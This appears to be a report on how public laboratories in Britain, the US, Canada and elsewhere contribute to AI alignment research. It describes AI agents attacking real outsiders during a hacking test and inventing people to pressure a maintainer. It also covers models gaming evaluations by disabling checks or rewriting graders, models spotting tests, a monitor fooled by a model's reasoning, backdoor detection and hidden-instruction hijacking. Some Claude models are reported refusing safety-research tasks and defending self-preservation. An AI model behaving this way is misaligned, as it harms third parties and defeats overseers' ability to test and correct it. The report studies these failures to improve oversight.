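A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 14,400 hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $43,000, so a £200,000 grant would pay for about six runs if none of it went to salaries. A controlled comparison needs at least two runs, and usually several. A model that needed a thousand times as much computation would cost about $43 million to train once, the full value of 160 such grants. University groups can therefore train small models to test an idea, and can run or adjust larger ones that somebody else has trained, but they can't normally afford to train a frontier model even once.

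Public computing can relax this limit somewhat. Civil Service World reports that the British government is paying for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national computing service for AI researchers. The larger machines would help most with experiments between these two sizes.

Comparing universities with companies by counting papers can mislead. Someone has to decide which papers are about alignment and how to credit those with both university and company authors. Academics also have more reason to write papers. Anthropic published its training experiments on Mythos 5 as a web post, and METR found its public incidents in system cards and a blog post, so a count of journal and conference papers would miss some of the most informative work from companies. It would also give a minor variation on a known method the same weight as a new method.

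The strongest reason to doubt the universities' case is that small models may not misbehave in the ways that matter. Anthropic's break-ins took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work per run. The agents that drove the attack on Hugging Face used unusually large amounts of reasoning and divided the work among themselves. A model with 6.9 billion parameters could not have sustained this, so an academic who studied only models of that size would never have seen the behaviour. Ten-year research programmes are also less useful if time is short, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in November 2026 that AI development might soon involve little or no human input.

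Academics have a reasonable answer to the first point. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier on some tasks, and a university can study their internal workings without a company's permission. Companies also release some of the evidence, as Anthropic did when it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Some mathematical questions about oversight do not depend on a model's size. But a promising result on a small model still needs to be tested on a large one, and universities will usually need help from a company or a well-equipped public laboratory to do that.

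The worry about time is harder to answer because nobody knows how much time is left. That uncertainty is a reason to fund both quick and slow work. Judging the slow work by whether it helps with next year's models would be a mistake.

### The case for a government that only tests

A government could test AI models, publish the results and help write standards while companies and universities develop alignment methods, just as governments crash-test cars without designing the airbags. NIST directs the US centre to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks". NIST gives no reasons, but there is a good argument for this focus.

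One argument for a government that only tests is impartiality. If a government institute invents a program for monitoring AI agents, and a company then submits a model that uses a rival program, the institute's staff may favor their own method without noticing. The company will suspect them of bias even if they have none. An institute that only tests avoids this problem because it has no method of its own to defend.

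Governments may also back a method too early. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor, a program that reads agents' transcripts afterward to look for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. If a government had developed a monitor that also read the reasoning, and had written it into a standard a year earlier, companies could have followed the standard and still missed the incident. A better standard would set the share of harmful actions a monitor must catch in a set of test cases and let developers work out how.

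A testing body can also be small. The US centre's $10 million would fund little research into new alignment methods, but it can pay for a useful number of evaluations, especially if companies provide their models voluntarily.

Testing alone works only if somebody else produces the alignment methods. Burnham wants countries to agree on four principles for AI, including that it does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong. The Prime Minister's Office says the UK institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Officials can write a standard for incident reporting fairly easily, but a standard for making AI do what people want is much harder to write because researchers still lack reliable ways to achieve it. If companies underfund research that mainly protects other people, a government that only tests may end up with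 standards that nobody knows how to meet.

Supporters can accept this and still keep the examiners separate. The state could pay universities for the methods through an ordinary research funder while a different agency did the testing. This would protect the examiners' impartiality, but it would cost much more than the testing body alone and bring the position quite close to the case for universities.

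A more awkward problem for testing is that models may behave differently when they think a setting is fake. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, but only when they said they thought the setting was fake, which it was. A tester could report the 33% accurately and still not know what Mythos 5.1 would do to a real company. As with sandbagging, finding out would require alignment research.

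The word "demonstrable" is also a problem, because demonstrating a risk usually takes research. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly misaligned Mythos 5 was, and Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A government body that waited for clear evidence would have learned about the problem after the damage.

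A supporter of testing only could reply that this caution stops officials from chasing speculative dangers, and that after the attack on Hugging Face, misaligned agents are a demonstrable risk in any ordinary sense. The US centre could therefore study them without a new mandate. Its funding would also allow this, since Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress as providing the $10 million for "research, standards, and testing".

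If the centre took this route, its researchers would look for hidden goals, study how models recognise tests, and check whether monitors can be fooled. The UK institute's alignment red team already does similar work. The two governments would differ mainly over whether public employees should also try to correct the faults through training.

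## What the UK institute has produced

The UK institute has published more on alignment than any other public laboratory. Its staff have worked on theory, looked for signs of misalignment in companies' models and written testing software. Its main grant scheme has funded about 60 projects elsewhere.

### Debate

Companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. This stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to rate correctly. To address this, Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, helped propose a different training method in 2018, while at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the winner.

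*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a software change that is too long for a person to check. A second system claims that one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, where the function calls a library (a package of ready-made code), saying the library doesn't behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly look up the version and decide who wins without reading the rest of the code. Over many debates, both systems should learn that false claims lose.

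The 2018 proposal included a theorem that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can only do short calculations will reach the right answer on problems far too large for the judge to work through alone.

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones and hiding a mistake among them. Its opponent may know that the argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake, in which case it can't win under the original rules. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had turned up in experiments by 2020. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found one way to avoid it, but their method required the debater to write out the whole argument, which gave up most of the saving in effort.

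Their newer method, prover-estimator debate, changes what each side has to do:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that claim in the same way, and so on until they reach one that a person can judge.

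Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps. One step is wrong, but neither side can tell which. Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice can win only by naming a step where Bob's figure is clearly off, and she can't. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100), so the judge has no reason to accept it.

Bob can also defeat a correct argument this way. If all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one, Bob can still answer 99% each time. Alice knows he is wrong, but each answer is off by only one percentage point, too little for her to win on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that Alice can find a "stable" argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For example, an argument based on 100 software tests would be stable if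 any 80 of them were enough to be convincing.

Under that assumption, they proved that an honest Alice who can solve the smaller problems wins against any dishonest Bob. They also proved that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using about as much computing power as she does, even if her argument is unstable. When arguments are unstable, the method therefore rejects some true answers but doesn't accept false ones. That is the safer kind of error, though the method would be of little use if most important arguments were unstable.

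The first published version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and they are now among the paper's authors. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, institute researchers Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what else a company would need before it could rely on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre.

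The company would have to show that:

- training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game;
- an agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases;
- further training during use keeps that fraction small; and
- mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument works only where no single decision matters very much. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the delay before the company retrains the agent, and T the number of time steps. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows roughly in proportion to ρk√T. That is about 100ρk over 10,000 steps and about 1,000ρk over a million, so the average loss per step falls tenfold. But if one decision could be catastrophic, ρ is enormous and the limit on total loss is too high to be reassuring.

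Several parts of the argument are missing. An agent might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to detect this, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and checking whether Alice's score drops, but they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The human judges also have to be right often enough. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but researchers have not found the same benefit when debaters and judges know about the same amount. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case for a system's alignment this way.

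*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases more generally. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers use a safety case to think about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to write theirs to justify existing systems. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, since it sets out in advance how to train the agent and keep training it. But it is still only a plan, and no company has tried to complete the argument.

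Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier company has been documented using any of these methods in production. A company could be using one without disclosing it, but the institute can't yet claim that debate has had much practical effect. Other researchers have taken up the method. The Australian government funded one such project with its own institute, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which cites both the safety case sketch and the prover-estimator paper.

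Some of the people who did this research have since left the institute. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from the institute's alignment team were starting a non-profit, now called Resolution. The founders include Irving and Jacob Pfau, who wrote the sketch with two others.

### Tests for sabotage

In April 2026 the institute published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5.

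Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model played the user and made up the results of any commands that the assistant ran. The researchers built each scenario from four choices:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself;
- the method, such as writing training data;
- whether the work would change the assistant itself or a different model; and
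- whether a user was present or the assistant worked alone.

An assistant that disliked the aim could quietly do the job badly. The researchers reported results for five sets of scenarios, some of which, for comparison, used ordinary aims such as better mathematics.

The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help. In some runs they wrote that a model's self-preservation could be worth protecting, and in others that a model should not help to train itself without human approval. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format some text describing the scenarios. Open refusals are far less dangerous than sabotage, but they hinder safety research.

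The models may also have noticed that they were in a test. Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 12.7% of cases when it answered without written reasoning and in 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so Souly and colleagues checked whether models could tell tests from real work. They collected records of their colleagues using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had the test software recreate the same tasks. Given one real record and one recreation, the best model picked out the test 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

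The models spotted the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the work was unusually sensitive. More realistic software can't fully solve this problem, because a real opportunity to sabotage safety research would also look unusual and might make a model suspicious too.

These results are some evidence that the four models weren't inclined to sabotage research. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5 because the institute couldn't read its full reasoning. The test would also miss a model that sabotages only when it is sure nobody will catch it.

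### The August 2026 incident report

The institute's most striking evidence of misalignment came from a capability test that went wrong. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

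In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

The institute was partly to blame. It had given the models open internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. This was common practice among testers, but the institute had not reconsidered the practice as models became more capable. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. That doesn't fully explain the problem, because in other runs a model misbehaved even when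 it had the instructions it needed. The institute says it is now building tighter network controls, introducing live monitoring and checking that its tasks have a permitted solution.

### What the institute learned from the incident

In November the institute published a follow-up study, for which it had shared findings with Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its malicious code. During long tasks, a model's software replaces the earlier part of its record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

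With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue its task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Testing alignment by asking a model questions can therefore miss harmful behaviour.

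When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad reasons for doubt than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it mentioned the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly bad reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, even by reaching false conclusions. They couldn't test this properly without Anthropic's training records.

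The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them several times. In each challenge, the model could try to attack someone unconnected to the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
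| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it thought the attack was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

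The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but their output also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. Anthropic may have made its models better behaved, or the models may have become better at detecting this kind of test, and the study can't separate the two. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because its output described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

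The AI Security Institute had already published results on GPT-6 Astra in September, reporting that the model carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the institute's researchers describe how the model often considered what its instructions allowed and attacked anyway, sometimes after deciding that the outsider was a permitted target. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

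Both accounts could be true. OpenAI was summarising a suite of alignment tests, and a model can improve on most of them while getting worse on hard hacking tasks. But a customer who read only OpenAI's overview could easily have missed the problem.

### Inspect

The institute also writes software for other testers. Its best-known program is Inspect, which it released for free in 2024. To write a test in Inspect, a researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow (which may include tools such as a web browser) and a way to score the results. The researcher can run the same test on models from different companies and keep a full log of what each one did. This saves work and lets other people repeat a test or look for mistakes in it.

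Anthropic used Inspect to build Petri, a program in which one AI model tests another in made-up situations, and the institute then adapted Petri for its own sabotage tests. Researchers elsewhere also use these tools. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces the attack on Hugging Face and was partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, cites a version called Inspect Petri. The institute's newer program, optstop, reduces the cost of testing by running more trials only where the results are still uncertain.

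Inspect may well be the institute's most widely used contribution to alignment research. But it is equally useful for testing whether a model can hack or help with a weapon, so its popularity is weak evidence of how much alignment research anyone is doing.

### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, which was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. New backers helped bring the total to £27 million by 20 February 2026. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries that day, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

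UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a panel made the final choice. Fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum from the institute's Challenge Fund.

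One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue its own goals as little as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.

Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann, of Yale, and Stephen Morris, of MIT. They study how to design rules for people who know things that the rule-maker doesn't, as in an auction. An AI developer has a similar problem with a model whose aims it can't see. Designers can also decide what an AI system remembers, which they can't do with a person, and the project looks at how they could use this to influence the system's behaviour. In September 2026 Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh published *Mechanism Design for Alignment and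 Control*, which appears to come from this project.

The clearest result so far is mostly negative. It concerns alignment midtraining, a proposed way to align a model by training it on many documents about good behaviour before teaching it to follow instructions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), supported by the Alignment Project, tested this method on models of up to about 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit.

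The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. On later problems where the two conflicted, a model that had also been trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The resulting model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a tester who only chatted with it would have noticed little difference.

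In another experiment, the documents covered all seven rules but the later examples covered only five. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without documents about the charter. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps but can't make up for flawed or incomplete training later. Companies publish few details about their own versions of the method, which may be better, but any company that relies on midtraining has good reason to check for this weakness.

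The AI Security Institute originally expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, but the change came in the same year that several members of the team behind the project left for Resolution. The institute now competes for people with Resolution, which has a single philanthropic grant worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's budget (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

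### Use by companies, and what would have happened anyway

UK AISI has mostly tested models' capabilities, which are the main subject of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public account of two years of model testing. The Alignment Project's £27 million, part of which came from other organisations, equals only about five months of the institute's £66 million yearly budget. Alignment has probably become a larger share of the institute's own research since the July incident, given that its red team has published two substantial studies of why models exceed their instructions.

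Anthropic's fix for the refusals is the one clear case of a company changing a model's behaviour because of the institute's alignment tests. Anthropic also uses Inspect. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving instead emphasises the institute's influence on governments. In Irving's first few days there, officials asked for help with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. That is useful, but it depended on having an expert to ask rather than on any particular piece of research.

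Some of the research would probably have happened without the institute. Irving was working on debate long before joining, and the prover-estimator paper originally had three authors, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind. The safety case sketch is a stronger example of new work, since Buhl and colleagues describe it as the first detailed sketch to focus on alignment. Irving used to think that most technical safety research belonged inside companies, but now calls that "a bad take" because company researchers tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies.

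It is harder to judge whether the grants led to research that would not otherwise have happened. UK AISI's *Grants* page says that the Challenge Fund is for such research, but every applicant has a reason to claim that their project qualifies. Another Alignment Project grant went to the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli to test a more predictable way of training models. Silverstein had already helped to develop the method, so the money mainly pays for a larger test. Bergemann and Morris are known for work in a different field, so their grant is more likely to have changed what they worked on. The institute could get better evidence by checking what happened to the 41 shortlisted proposals that it turned down. If most of them went ahead with other money, the funded ones might have done so too.

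## What laboratories in the United States, Canada, China and Singapore have produced

Most public laboratories outside Britain have tested AI models rather than looked for ways to align them, though some of the tests are useful to alignment researchers. In the United States, the work closest to alignment came from an intelligence programme on hidden triggers, not from the US centre.

### How models cheat on tests

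In December 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, published a study of AI agents cheating on the centre's evaluations. Staff used a language model to search the records of past tests for cheating, and people checked each successful case it found. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it works in practice, so that the score no longer measures what it should.

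Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to recover a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved puzzles three times by looking up the solution online, and its older model o3 did so once. Other agents passed the scoring program's checks without completing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known software flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, which was all the scoring program checked for. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it just switched off the check.

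Successful cheating was rare on most tests. NIST found it in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by copying from a later version of the code and 0.2% by gaming the scoring. The rate was much higher, at least 4.8%, on the centre's private version of CVE-Bench, which has only 15 tasks. Cheating at that rate could change the ranking of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

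CAISI reports in its detailed results that failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench string without solving the puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited their own copy of a target's code, presumably to weaken the real target. Others rewrote the tests that would grade them, but the scoring program restored the originals before grading.

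CAISI did this study to make its scores more reliable, and it advises testers to read the transcripts, close the loopholes and tell models the rules. It has since published a follow-up, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The study's results are also evidence about alignment, since Anthropic and OpenAI both traced serious misbehaviour partly to training that rewarded cheating.

The strength of that evidence depends on what the models had been told. The centre gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, and a model that looks something up when nobody has forbidden it may have misunderstood the task. Switching off a failing check is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because nobody who reports a bug wants that. Finding out why a model does it, and how to train it not to, would take a different kind of study.

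### Assessments of Chinese models

CAISI has also published comparisons of Chinese open-weight models with American ones. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and in spring 2026 it said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

To combine results from many tests, the centre borrows a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. From the record of which models solved which tasks, it estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

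p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The centre scores ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own published results had suggested a gap of about two months. Part of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it could not have picked tests because V4 Pro had scored poorly on them.

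In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested both the capabilities of the Beijing company's model and its resistance to hijacking. It found that the model matched the overall ability of an American model released six months earlier. A hijacking attack hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that an agent follows them instead of its user's. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks in the test. When CAISI ran a program that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

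GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, such as those for help with sabotage, but it never refused when the centre gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Its safeguards seem to depend on how malicious a request sounds. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals.

Nearly all of this work tests capabilities and safeguards. The hijacking tests come closest to alignment, because a hijacked agent no longer does what its user wants, although an outsider causes the failure. The centre's mandate also covers backdoors in foreign models, but the GLM-5.2 assessment includes no test for them. The centre may have done more such work without publishing it, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

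### Hidden triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears, such as a particular word in the prompt. Ordinary tests miss it because they are unlikely to include the trigger. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI to develop software that could check a model for trojans before deployment.

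*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Universities and companies built the detectors, and staff at NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia, a Department of Energy national laboratory, tested them. The testers trained models with and without trojans, kept a set of them secret, and scored the detectors on telling the two kinds apart.

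The two approaches that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked much less well on large models, where a trojan leaves a relatively faint trace. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably makes the model behave strangely. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got bigger.

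On the programme's test of large language models, the best detector from each of four teams scored 1.0, which means it ranked every trojaned model as more suspicious than every clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the test included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans. The scores varied widely, and the lowest was little better than guessing.

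This is a serious weakness because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need one that works every time. But twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier test on models that answer questions about a text, weaker trojans made much less difference, lowering the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research and development centre, the same kind of body as those that MITRE runs. Its researchers also looked inside models with trojans. One technique, a linear probe, works as follows:

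1. Record the model's internal activity on inputs that set off the trojan, and take the average.
2. Do the same for inputs that don't.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction.
4. Flag any new input whose activity lies far enough along that direction.

The researchers tried this on 40 language models. The best probe for each trojan scored 0.935 on average, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Probes scored 0.998 where the testers had trained the model to give its bad response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 where the response could come later. The signal had usually appeared by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. But building a probe requires examples of the trigger, which someone checking an unfamiliar model won't have.

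Another experiment used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature might respond to words about music. The researchers compared a clean model with a trojaned model whose trigger was the word "playfully", and used "talkative" as a harmless control. They looked at 16,384 features in each layer and could not find one for the trojan. The experiment covered only one trojaned model, so it doesn't rule the method out.

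The researchers also tried to make triggers recognisable to people. Trigger inversion on an image model often produces a meaningless pattern, so they used an image generator to make the pattern more realistic. In a competition, 100 people tried to name each trigger from eight options. 92% correctly identified a clownfish, but only 5% identified a texture like elephant skin, which is worse than guessing.

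Reese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain it has gone. They also report that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts that look like trojans, such as associating cows with grass, and that these caused false alarms. Detectors tended to work best on the set of models their builders had practised on. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the main tests than combining several from one team. The programme didn't cover agents, advanced reasoning models or models much above seven billion parameters.

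TrojAI began as security research, but a model with a trojan is much like one that misbehaves only after testing ends. In TrojAI, people planted the bad behaviour, often with a fixed word or phrase as the trigger. A misaligned model could develop the behaviour without anyone planting it, and the trigger could be as vague as an apparent lack of monitoring. Detectors that struggle with planted trojans will probably struggle more with these models. Still, the programme gave researchers a large collection of models and a record of which ones contain trojans, which they usually lack.

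### The Department of Energy's laboratories

Apart from Sandia's part in TrojAI, the department's laboratories have mainly worked on keeping dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it. The best-documented example is a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic built it with the national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

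The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knew which questions would worry a weapons expert, but much of that knowledge is secret. After its staff spent a year testing Claude, the agency drew up a list of warning signs it could legally share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations either, so the two sides checked the classifier on invented ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300.

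The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of about 300. A classifier that wrongly flags up to about 4% of harmless prompts could plausibly make no mistakes on 80 of them. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations.

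In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second program that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. It seems useful, and a company could hardly have built it without government secrets. But it guards against malicious users and does not make Claude itself better aligned.

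Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI have studied a similar danger. In an experiment at a biology laboratory, AI models guided people without expertise through engineering *E. coli* to make insulin and then purifying it. Los Alamos says the findings show how AI can help novices with complex biological work, whether beneficial or harmful. The experiment is a capability test, and it is more informative than a written exam because it measures what people can do with a model's help.

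Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory may be moving closer to alignment research. Its *Scientific ML* page mentions new research on sparse autoencoders, the tool that failed to find the trojan in TrojAI. But interpretability is a small part of the laboratory's AI work. Its *AI at LLNL* page emphasises nuclear deterrence, new materials, fusion and manufacturing. Livermore also leads 10 early projects in the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI, on subjects from fusion to quantum technology.

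### Canada

The Canadian institute mostly pays academics to do its research. CIFAR runs the research programme and can draw on three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The programme covers much more than alignment. One of its larger teams is working on how courts can deal with fabricated evidence, and another on AI systems that work badly for speakers of some dialects. In March 2026 CIFAR awarded over $1 million in further funding for research on both social and technical problems in AI safety.

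Canada's clearest alignment research is its four projects in the Alignment Project, two at Amii and two at Vector. Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that CIFAR would contribute up to $1 million. The four projects cost $165,000 each for the first year, or $660,000 in total. Extending them all for a second year at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, so CIFAR would need more money or help from the Alignment Project's other backers.

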